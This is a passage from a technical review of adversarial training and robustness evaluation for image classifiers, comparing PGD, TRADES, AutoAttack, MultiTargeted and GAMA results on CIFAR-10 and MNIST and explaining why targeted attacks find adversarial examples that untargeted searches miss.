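Mądry and colleagues also claimed that a gradient step on any worst-case example lowers the worst-case loss, even when several examples tie for the highest loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. To see how the claim can fail, suppose that a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and that an image has two adversarial examples with losses $1 + 2a + b$ and $1 - 2a + b$. At $a = b = 0$, both losses are 1. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient of the first loss moves the weights to $a = -0.2$ and $b = -0.1$. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, which is the new worst-case loss. A smaller step would also raise the worst-case loss, but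 by less.

Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients of several adversarial examples. In this case, a step of the same size against the average gradient lowers both losses to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to language models, explains that making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others.

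Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties seem common, because many distinct peaks in the restart experiments had almost the same loss. With a near-tie, a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss, but a step of practical size may not.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the combined gradients made robustness rise faster early in training. However, ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this. Danskin's theorem therefore helps motivate PGD training but doesn't explain its success. Better evidence comes from experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

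### A nearly linear loss

If the loss were exactly linear within the threat model, its gradient would be the same everywhere. An attacker could maximize the loss in a single step by shifting every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and gradient masking would be impossible. The loss of PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 is fairly close to linear.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight-line forecast made at the original image:

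$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x) \right|$$

They trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different numbers of PGD steps, then tested each network with the strong MultiTargeted attack:

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
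| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. On that scale, an attacker can't use a forecast that may be wrong by 10 but can rely on one that is wrong by at most about 0.1.

When the search used in training went from two steps to four, the departure from linearity fell about a hundredfold and robust accuracy rose from zero to 46%. Going from four steps to sixteen added only 0.23 points, which is within the margin of error. This supports Mądry and colleagues' view that a short search is enough for training. If the four-step search had been missing many important adversarial examples, the sixteen-step search should have helped more.

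Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found a similar change in networks that had already finished ordinary training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for another 20 passes through the data (epochs) on adversarial examples from DeepFool. The curvature of its loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes, fell sharply. At a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network's accuracy was:

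| Network | One gradient step | DeepFool | 7 PGD steps | 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, testing with a single gradient step would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 38 points. Afterward, the single-step estimate was only 4 points above the estimate from 20-step PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, since the network had become more robust but simple attacks now worked nearly as well as complex ones.

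Low curvature can also make a network more robust, not just easier to test. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the prediction changes, the gradient has length $g$, and the loss curves upward at a rate ν in the gradient's direction. If that is also the direction of greatest curvature, and a quadratic curve describes the loss well, the smallest change that fools the network has ℓ2 length

$$r = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{g^2}} - 1\right)$$

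With $g = c = 1$, the length is 0.5 when ν is 4 and approaches 1 as ν approaches zero. Flattening the loss would therefore double the size of the perturbation an attacker needs.

These measurements alone don't show that low curvature causes robustness, since adversarial training might produce both independently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalizing curvature directly, without adversarial examples. Their larger CIFAR-10 network kept 41.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.8% for PGD training and 0.0% for ordinary training. The curvature-penalized network later kept 38.50% under AutoAttack. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the robustness.

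Qin and colleagues ran a similar test by penalizing γ. They used only two PGD steps to find the largest departure from linearity, and the trained network kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack. With adversarial training using the same number of steps, accuracy fell to 0%.

They also found that a linear loss made weak attacks more accurate as tests of robustness. When they replaced a weaker attack with their strongest one, measured robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points for a network trained with their penalty and by 5.6 points for a PGD-trained one. They suspected that ordinary PGD training still leaves some gradient masking.

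Gowal and colleagues also checked linearity by computing the gradient of every logit at 100 random points in the threat model around each of ten test images. They measured how far the gradients agreed using singular values, which show how much of a set of vectors lies along each of several independent directions. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients lay mostly along a few directions, which suggests nearly linear behavior. MNIST networks were less linear. This isn't a strict test of linearity, because gradients that lie along one line can still differ in length. But an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so direction matters most.

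However, a network with a smoother loss is not always more robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared two small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing, using 20-step PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under PGD at 0.1, their accuracies were similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. But the average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. The network with less steady gradients was slightly more robust, at least under PGD, the only attack Durgule used.

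Durgule puts more weight on the fact that the two networks had similar loss curves under attack but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% at a budget of 0.2. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the loss curves came from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust.

### What happens when the training attack is too weak

Training against a single gradient step shows what PGD training avoids. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 architecture in three ways and measured its accuracy at ε = 8/255:

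| Training | Unaltered images | One gradient step | 7 PGD steps | 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One gradient step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained against a one-step attack was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. One-step attack images made on an ordinary network of the same size lowered the trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, compared with 95.1% for images made on the trained network itself, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

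Training on one-step examples lowers the loss only where the single step lands. The loss on an image can then be 0.5 at the original, 3.0 halfway along the step and 0.3 at the end. The one-step attack lands at the end, where the loss is lower than at the original, while a PGD attack with shorter steps passes through the middle and finds the peak. A network would have to distort its loss in many more places to defeat several steps from a random start.

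Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. This is more likely when the attack's steps are too large or it starts at the unaltered image instead of a random point, and with some learning rates and training lengths. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a typical case, in which the drop came around epoch 13, as accuracy under the one-step attack jumped on both training and test images. Ordinary overfitting would have raised that accuracy only on the training images, so the network had overfitted to the weak attack.

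But a network trained with only one step can also hold up. Wong, Rice and Kolter's network, trained with one step from random starts, kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Wong and colleagues recommend checking PGD accuracy on a few training images during training and stopping if it collapses. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports that another one-step run with random starts collapsed after about 70 epochs. With learned starting points instead of random ones, the network reached 52.81% accuracy under ten-step PGD, close to the 53.33% from PGD training, and took a third of the time to train.

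These models seem to have held up because the training attack kept finding strong adversarial examples until training ended. A nearly linear loss probably helps a short search find strong examples, and training on those examples probably keeps the loss that way. If the search starts to fail, the network trains on easy examples, the loss becomes more jagged, and the search does even worse. No experiment described here tests this loop directly, but it would explain why the collapse is so sudden.

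### Do gradient attacks prove anything about gradient-trained models?

PGD-trained networks may have held up under AutoAttack only because they learned to resist attacks that use gradients. PGD is one such attack, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks also use gradients.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it offers a partial check. If a network's gradients concealed many adversarial examples, Square Attack should find some that the gradient attacks miss. Croce and Hein ran each attack on all 10,000 test images:

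| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 59.43% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 66.63% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.64% | 61.30% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 59.09% | 64.22% | 33.61% | 29.35% |

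Square Attack left the network of Mądry and colleagues with 53.10% accuracy, nine points above the AutoAttack figure, and it was also the weaker attack on the other two PGD-trained networks. This comparison alone doesn't establish that the three networks are robust, because Square Attack also did worse than cross-entropy APGD on the last two defenses in the table, by about 5 points, yet both collapsed.

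After targeted APGD had attacked the three PGD-trained networks, the rest of the ensemble, including the gradient-free Square Attack, fooled them on only 24, 2 and 1 more images, compared with 426 more on the bilateral network. So when a gradient search fails to fool a PGD-trained network on an image, a gradient-free search almost always fails too.

Attacks transferred from another network are also evidence that the gradients were not misleading. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps to alter images against an independently trained copy of their network, and the original classified 64.2% of them correctly. When attacked directly, it classified 50.0% correctly. If its gradients had been misleading, the images made on the copy should have fooled it more often than the direct attack did.

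All of these attacks could still be missing the same adversarial examples, and only a mathematical proof of robustness could rule that out. But gradient-free attacks would probably have exposed any large-scale gradient masking in these networks, and they have found almost none.

### TRADES runs that mask gradients

A multi-step training attack does not always prevent masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times with TRADES, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these results:

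| Run | Unaltered images | Ten-step PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Under ten-step PGD, the unstable run looked four points more robust than the other run, but it was only about half as robust. Comparing Square Attack with the gradient attacks, a check that PGD-trained networks pass, exposed the problem because Square Attack was much stronger on the unstable run.

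Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of batch size, the number of images per training step, and β, the weight that TRADES puts on robustness. The number of unstable runs was:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
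| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. With β = 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, but none were unstable at 0.01.

To find out when masking began, they measured how close PGD had come to finishing its search. The First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) estimates how much more the loss could rise if the attack moved from its final image $x^{(k)}$ to the best point in the threat model, assuming that the gradient stayed the same:

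$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^{(k)}) = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)})\|_1 - (x^{(k)} - x) \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)})$$

Here $x$ is the original image. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the budget is 8 and the final gradient is (0.1, −0.05). If the attack has raised the first value by 8 and lowered the second by 8, FOSC is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, because no permitted move looks better according to the gradient. If it has raised both by 8, FOSC is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, because the second value is at the wrong limit. A high average FOSC means that PGD often stops at points where the gradient still indicates a better permitted move.

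In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed. In some later epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones, much as in catastrophic overfitting.

Li and colleagues blame the attack that TRADES uses in training. TRADES minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

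where KL measures the difference between the network's predictions $f$ on the original and altered images. Ordinary PGD training pushes the prediction away from the correct label, but the TRADES attack pushes it away from whatever the network predicted for the original. The network can therefore lower this term by making its two predictions hard for the attack to separate.

They tested this by replacing the training attack with ordinary PGD on the labels and leaving the rest of TRADES unchanged. The average gap between ten-step PGD and AutoAttack was 4.2 points, compared with 14.7 for unstable runs and 4.3 for regular ones. This is good evidence that the training attack caused the large gap in unstable runs, though replacing it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 3 points. A milder remedy was to monitor FOSC and add random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever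 it passed a threshold. That brought AutoAttack accuracy back to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which had improved robustness on CIFAR-10, didn't help here. All ten runs at β = 3 were unstable with it, compared with seven without it. The method flattens the loss with respect to the weights, which evidently doesn't guarantee that the loss is smooth with respect to the image.

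The problem may be less common in practice than these counts suggest. Most of the experiments kept the learning rate constant, but trainers usually lower it over time. When Li and colleagues lowered it, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, but none of the three at β = 3 were. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs across the three values of β was unstable. The TRADES network in the 2020 re-evaluation shows no sign of the problem, since Square Attack and the other attacks found almost no adversarial examples that targeted APGD had missed.

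## What accounts for the few points these models lost?

The original tests of PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks typically missed adversarial examples for a few hundred of the 10,000 images. Some of the attacks stopped too early or used poor step sizes, and nearly all maximized a loss that can be high at a point the network still classifies correctly. Gradient masking explains few of the misses.

### Dividing up the drop

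Croce and Hein's separate results for each attack allow a rough split between these two faults. APGD on cross-entropy uses the customary loss, so the points lost there come mainly from a better search. Targeted DLR changes the loss, and the full ensemble adds whatever the other attacks find. The brackets show how many points each stage took off:

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
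|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% (2.29) | 44.28% (0.47) | 44.04% (0.24) |
| Engstrom | 53.29% | 51.72% (1.57) | 49.32% (2.40) | 49.25% (0.07) |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% (1.15) | 53.10% (2.18) | 53.08% (0.02) |
| Carmon | 62.5% | 61.74% (0.76) | 59.54% (2.20) | 59.53% (0.01) |
| Hendrycks | 57.4% | 57.23% (0.17) | 54.94% (2.29) | 54.92% (0.02) |
| Rice | 58% | 57.00% (1.00) | 53.43% (3.57) | 53.42% (0.01) |
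| Rice, CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 20.57% (7.53) | 18.98% (1.59) | 18.95% (0.03) |

The better search accounts for about three quarters of the Mądry network's drop. The change of loss function matters more on the other CIFAR-10 networks, accounting for 78% of the Rice network's drop. Combining the attacks adds at most a quarter of a point to the drop.

The split is only approximate, because Croce and Hein ran each attack on the whole test set rather than on the images the previous attack had left. On the Mądry network, 4,475 images survived APGD on cross-entropy and 4,428 survived targeted DLR. At least 4,404 survived both, since that many survived the whole ensemble. Targeted DLR therefore broke between 47 and 71 images that cross-entropy had missed, so the new loss contributed between 0.47 and 0.71 points. For the Rice network on CIFAR-10, the same reasoning gives 357 or 358 images, so uncertainty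 about the overlap hardly matters there. The rounding of its reported 58% matters more, because the first stage could account for anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

More than 80% of the CIFAR-100 network's drop comes before the loss changes, which makes it look like an exception. A better search can't be the reason, because ordinary fixed-step PGD leaves the network with 20.5% to 21.1% accuracy, about the same as APGD. The likelier cause is the suspected mix-up between an early and a late version of the network. If the starting point is the 21.4% that Rice and colleagues measured for the late version, the three stages take off only 0.8, 1.6 and 0.03 points.

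### Better searches on the same loss

The reported 47.04% for the Mądry network comes from a single run of 20 PGD steps, which is too short. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, compared several ways of strengthening that attack without changing the loss:

| Attack on the Mądry network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| PGD with random step sizes, 20 steps | 45.92% |
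| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | 45.21% |
| PGD with random step sizes, 100 steps | 45.20% |

Their own method multiplies each pixel value's step by a separate random factor, which makes the search less likely to bounce between the same positions. It gains more than a point at 20 steps but less than a tenth of a point at 100. Running PGD for longer accounts for 1.75 of the 2.29 points in the first stage, and APGD's self-adjusting step size accounts for most of the rest.

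Running PGD for more steps doesn't always make it a stronger attack. On the Engstrom network, Sriramanan and colleagues ran it for 100 steps and measured 53.49% accuracy, slightly above the reported figure. APGD with the same number of steps lowered accuracy to 51.78%. Croce and Hein's PGD, with a step size of a quarter of ε and five restarts, came close to that at 51.90%. The step size was therefore probably the main problem.

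Restarts help very little once the search is good. Increasing the number of APGD runs on cross-entropy from one to five lowered accuracy by 0.19 points on the Mądry network, 0.20 on Engstrom and 0.24 on Rice. If the missing adversarial examples had merely been hard to reach by climbing this loss, four more runs should have found more of them.

### Is it the loss or the targeting?

Targeted DLR differs from cross-entropy in two ways, since it uses another formula and it aims at one wrong class at a time. Croce and Hein also ran DLR without targets, which helps to separate the two. The untargeted attacks below had five restarts each:

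| Network | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Engstrom | 51.52% | 52.65% | 49.32% |
| TRADES | 55.08% | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| Carmon | 61.47% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Rice | 56.76% | 55.72% | 53.43% |

Untargeted DLR is more than a point worse than cross-entropy on the Mądry and Engstrom networks, so the whole improvement there comes from targeting. Targeting accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on the Rice network and roughly half on the other two.

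The plain margin loss does no better than cross-entropy on the first two networks either, leaving accuracy at about 45.6% and 51.94%. This may be why the problem went unnoticed for so long. Someone who suspected cross-entropy in 2017 would naturally have tried the margin loss, but it appeared to make the attack weaker, since 20 steps of PGD on the Mądry network left accuracy at 47.76% with the margin loss and 47.04% with cross-entropy.

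### How an untargeted attack picks the wrong class

Gowal and colleagues explain the benefit of targeting with a one-dimensional example, and a version with numbers is easy to follow. Let the attacker change an image by a single amount $d$ between −1 and 1. There are two wrong classes, A and B, and each has a logit gap, meaning its logit minus the true class's logit:

$$g_A = -1 + 0.8d, \qquad g_B = -1 - 1.2d$$

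The network misclassifies the image when either gap is positive. Class A's gap is never positive, since its highest value is −0.2, at $d = 1$. Class B's gap is positive when $d$ is below about −0.83, and is 0.2 at $d = -1$.

The margin loss is the larger of the two gaps. If $d$ starts above zero, class A has the larger gap and the loss rises to the right, so the attack moves to $d = 1$ and stays there, with the image still correctly classified. If $d$ starts below zero, the attack moves left and succeeds. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ of the time. An attack that targets A once and B once always succeeds, because $g_B$ rises to the left from every starting point.

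Restarts become less useful as good starting points become rarer. If class A's gap were $-0.3 + 0.2d$ instead, it would still never turn positive, but it would be the larger gap everywhere above $d = -0.5$. Only a quarter of random starts would then succeed, and at least one of two starts would succeed 44% of the time. Targeting B would still take one run. In an image with thousands of pixel values, good starts could be so rare that hundreds of restarts would find none.

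Cross-entropy does somewhat better in the original example. It includes both gaps, weighted by the probabilities of their classes, so it partly reflects how steeply B is rising even where A is slightly ahead. Its lowest point is at $d = 0.20$, and every start to the left of that succeeds, which covers 60% of random starts. With two random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. The same effect might explain why cross-entropy beats the untargeted margin loss on the Mądry and Engstrom networks, though nobody has tested this.

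But counting every class can also send an attack to the wrong place from any start. Suppose the attacker controls two amounts, $d_1$ and $d_2$, each between −1 and 1, and the gaps are

$$g_A = -1 + 0.95d_1 - 0.1d_2, \qquad g_B = -1 + 0.5d_1 + 0.4d_2$$

Only class A can win, and only near the corner (1, −1):

| Corner | $g_A$ | $g_B$ | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.15 | −0.10 | 1.02 | right |
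| (1, −1) | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.90 | wrong |

Cross-entropy rises with both $d_1$ and $d_2$ everywhere in the square, because class B gains more from a higher $d_2$ than class A loses. Its only peak is the corner (1, 1), where classes A and B both come close to winning but neither does. APGD's first step spans the whole permitted range, so it reaches that peak immediately. A better optimizer would find the same peak, and so would a thousand restarts, unless one of them started in the small misclassified corner. An attack that targets class A goes directly to the adversarial example.

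### The theorem behind MultiTargeted

Gowal and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called MultiTargeted. At each restart, it targets the next wrong class $t$ and maximizes the gap $z_t - z_y$. They used Adam, an optimizer that sets each pixel value's step from running averages of its past gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. On datasets with many classes, the attack can save time by targeting only the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

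They proved that the method can't fail on a network that is linear within the threat model. Suppose the network has $C$ classes, the threat model $S$ is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and every gap is linear on it:

$$g_t(\delta) = b_t + a_t \cdot \delta \quad \text{for all } \delta \in S$$

Then $C - 1$ runs of MultiTargeted, one for each wrong class, find a change with the highest margin loss anywhere in $S$.

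The proof is short. A linear function on a convex set has no false peaks, because from any point one can walk straight toward the maximum and rise all the way. Each run therefore reaches the highest value of its own gap. The margin loss is the largest of the gaps, and the order of two maximizations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \max_{t \neq y} g_t(\delta) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{\delta \in S} g_t(\delta)$$

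The largest gap across the $C - 1$ runs is thus the largest possible. If it is positive, the attack has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists.

Untargeted PGD has no such guarantee even on a linear network. The maximum of several linear functions has kinks where one function overtakes another, so the margin loss can have a separate peak for each class, as in the one-dimensional example. Gowal and colleagues state the result for cross-entropy too, but a targeted run may miss the point with the highest cross-entropy, as the two-amount example shows. This makes no difference in practice, because only the sign of the margin decides whether the image is misclassified.

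To measure how often untargeted PGD fails, researchers drew a million random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. Among the inputs that had an adversarial example, PGD on the margin loss with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when the allowed perturbation could reach both wrong classes, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was reachable. A more robust network leaves fewer classes reachable, so such failures could become more common as defenses improve.

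Real networks are only approximately linear, even after PGD training, and Gowal and colleagues give examples with non-convex sets in which untargeted PGD is more likely to succeed than targeted PGD. The theorem therefore makes targeted attacks a sensible choice for these networks, but it doesn't prove that they find every adversarial example.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. With the same number of gradient steps, targeted attacks did better than untargeted ones on all four adversarially trained networks tested. On three of them, they were clearly better even when aimed at only the two most likely wrong classes. The exception was a Mądry network, where targeted DLR also gains least over cross-entropy. It is unclear why that network differs. Adding restarts to the untargeted attack had stopped helping, and one targeted run per class lowered accuracy more than hundreds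 of untargeted restarts.

### How attackers wore down one network

The Mądry network has the longest public record of attacks, which makes it a good check on this account. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first opened it to attack without releasing its weights, then published them in December 2017 and began a leaderboard for white-box attacks. Together with later papers, the record runs as follows:

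| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | 45.21% |
| 2019 | FAB | 44.51% |
| October 2019 | PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 44.51% |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted, 1,000 steps, 20 restarts per class | 44.05% |
| October 2019 | PGD and MultiTargeted combined | 44.03% |
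| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The October 2019 results separate the effect of the loss function from that of more computation. PGD with ten restarts of 20 steps takes 200 gradient steps per image. The long PGD attack took 180,000, or 900 times as many, and lowered accuracy by a further 0.70 points. MultiTargeted also took 180,000 steps and lowered it by another 0.46. AutoAttack's targeted APGD takes only 900 steps and leaves accuracy at 44.28%, lower than the long PGD attack did.

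These comparisons are valid only if everyone attacked the same weights. Mądry and colleagues released two networks trained in the same way, a secret one and a public one that people could practice on before the secret one came out. The leaderboard figures and Gowal and colleagues' figures in the table are for the secret network, but Gowal and colleagues used the public network for their experiment on the number of restarts and target classes.

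Croce and Hein don't specify which network they attacked, but it was probably the secret one. The reported accuracy they list is the leaderboard's 47.04%, and their result differs from Gowal and colleagues' by a single image. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to match so closely. The original paper's figures, 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, differ from the 87.14% and 47.04% listed for this network, so they probably come from another training run.

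### Getting most of the gain from one run

Attacking every class separately is expensive. Sriramanan and colleagues found a way to get most of the benefit without choosing a target. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximizes

$$L = \max_{i \neq y} p_i(\tilde{x}) - p_y(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \sum_i \left(p_i(\tilde{x}) - p_i(x)\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered one. The first two terms are the margin loss, computed on probabilities instead of logits. The last term rewards any change in the network's output. Its weight λ shrinks steadily to zero during the run, so it influences the early direction of the search but not the final goal.

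The gradient of the last term shows what it does:

$$2\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i(\tilde{x}) - p_i(x)\right) \nabla p_i(\tilde{x})$$

The extra term weights each class's gradient in proportion to how far that class's probability has moved. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.70 for the true class, 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B, and after a few steps they are 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19. The margin loss still pushes toward A because A is more probable than B. But B has risen by 0.09 and A by only 0.01, so the extra term gives B's gradient nine times as much weight as A's. The attack can therefore switch to B, while an ordinary untargeted attack would not push toward B until it became more probable than A.

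A single run of 100 steps comes close to what targeted DLR achieves with 900:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | GAMA, one run | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 51.78% | 50.04% | 49.32% |
| TRADES | 55.30% | 53.29% | 53.10% |
| Carmon | 61.81% | 59.81% | 59.54% |
| Rice | 56.93% | 53.77% | 53.43% |

GAMA recovers between 71% and 91% of the gain. This supports the explanation from the toy examples, because GAMA is untargeted and takes no extra steps, and differs only in choosing a better early direction. Five restarts improve it by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Targeting the five most likely classes lowers the Rice network's accuracy to 53.45%, three images away from AutoAttack's result.

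GAMA works with probabilities, so its gradient can round to zero when a network's logits are very large. DLR avoids this problem, which doesn't matter on these networks but would on others.

The exact form of a targeted loss seems to matter little on robust networks. MultiTargeted uses the plain logit gap, without DLR's denominator. Adding it to AutoAttack lowers the robust accuracy RobustBench lists for one strong CIFAR-10 model from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000.

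### Small errors, small advances

Untargeted attacks moved in the wrong direction far more often on networks trained with feature scattering than on PGD-trained networks. It seems misleading to call the much smaller errors on PGD-trained networks gradient masking, because the usual attack still finds the great majority of the adversarial examples that any known attack can find.

The examples that PGD misses don't seem to matter much for training either. Sriramanan and colleagues trained networks with TRADES and used GAMA, a stronger attack, to generate some of the training examples. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.75% to 49.62% on a small network and from 53.18% to 53.32% on a large one. The gains should have been larger if the ordinary training attack had been missing important examples.

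Errors of this size are serious when comparing defenses, however, because they differ from one network to the next and can reverse a ranking, as the 2020 re-evaluation showed. Even the choice of software can shift the result. When Rice and colleagues replaced the TRADES project's PGD code with their own, the accuracy of two networks fell by 0.9 points each. That drop is nearly as large as the 1.1-point margin by which their early-stopped network had beaten the best published TRADES figure.

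Gowal and colleagues found that one apparent advance on ImageNet disappeared under the MultiTargeted attack. Xie and colleagues had released two adversarially trained networks, one with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal signals. At a budget of 16/255, the network with the extra layers looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers made some wrong classes unreachable, which left untargeted PGD fewer ways to succeed. MultiTargeted could still find the classes that remained reachable because it tries them one at a time.

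## Why do attacks rank differently on MNIST?

Against PGD-trained networks, Square Attack was the weakest part of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10's color photographs but the strongest on MNIST's handwritten digits. The usual limit on pixel changes for MNIST is ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, because the digits stay readable under much larger changes.

Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks. Zhang and colleagues, like Gowal and colleagues, built theirs with methods designed to make robustness provable. Ding and colleagues trained theirs to keep the decision boundary far from each image, and Jang and colleagues trained theirs against a second network that learns to produce attacks. Taghanaki and colleagues transformed their network's internal features.

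| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 96.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |
| Gowal | 93.88% | 94.79% | 93.93% | 97.03% | 92.88% | 92.83% |
| TRADES | 95.60% | 93.60% | 93.58% | 94.62% | 92.97% | 92.81% |
| Ding | 92.59% | 94.58% | 94.62% | 95.37% | 91.42% | 91.40% |
| Atzmon | 97.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% |
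| Mądry | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Jang | 94.61% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |
| Wong | 88.77% | 86.68% | 86.34% | 88.28% | 83.07% | 82.93% |
| Taghanaki | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Square Attack beat every gradient attack on the first eight networks, by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and tied with targeted APGD at zero on the ninth. On each of those eight, out of 10,000 images, the three gradient attacks together broke only 1 to 16 that Square Attack had not.

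On the Gowal, Ding and Mądry networks, Square Attack was the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that lowered accuracy below the reported figure. The original test of the Mądry network used 50 restarts of 100 PGD steps, which was more thorough than any single gradient attack in AutoAttack.

### More starting points, not a better loss

The Mądry networks for the two datasets come from the same team and the same kind of training, which makes them a convenient pair to compare:

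| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy, one run | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| APGD on cross-entropy, five runs | 89.40% | 44.56% |
| APGD on untargeted DLR, five runs | 89.75% | 46.03% |
| APGD on targeted DLR, nine runs | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| Square Attack, one run | 88.56% | 53.10% |

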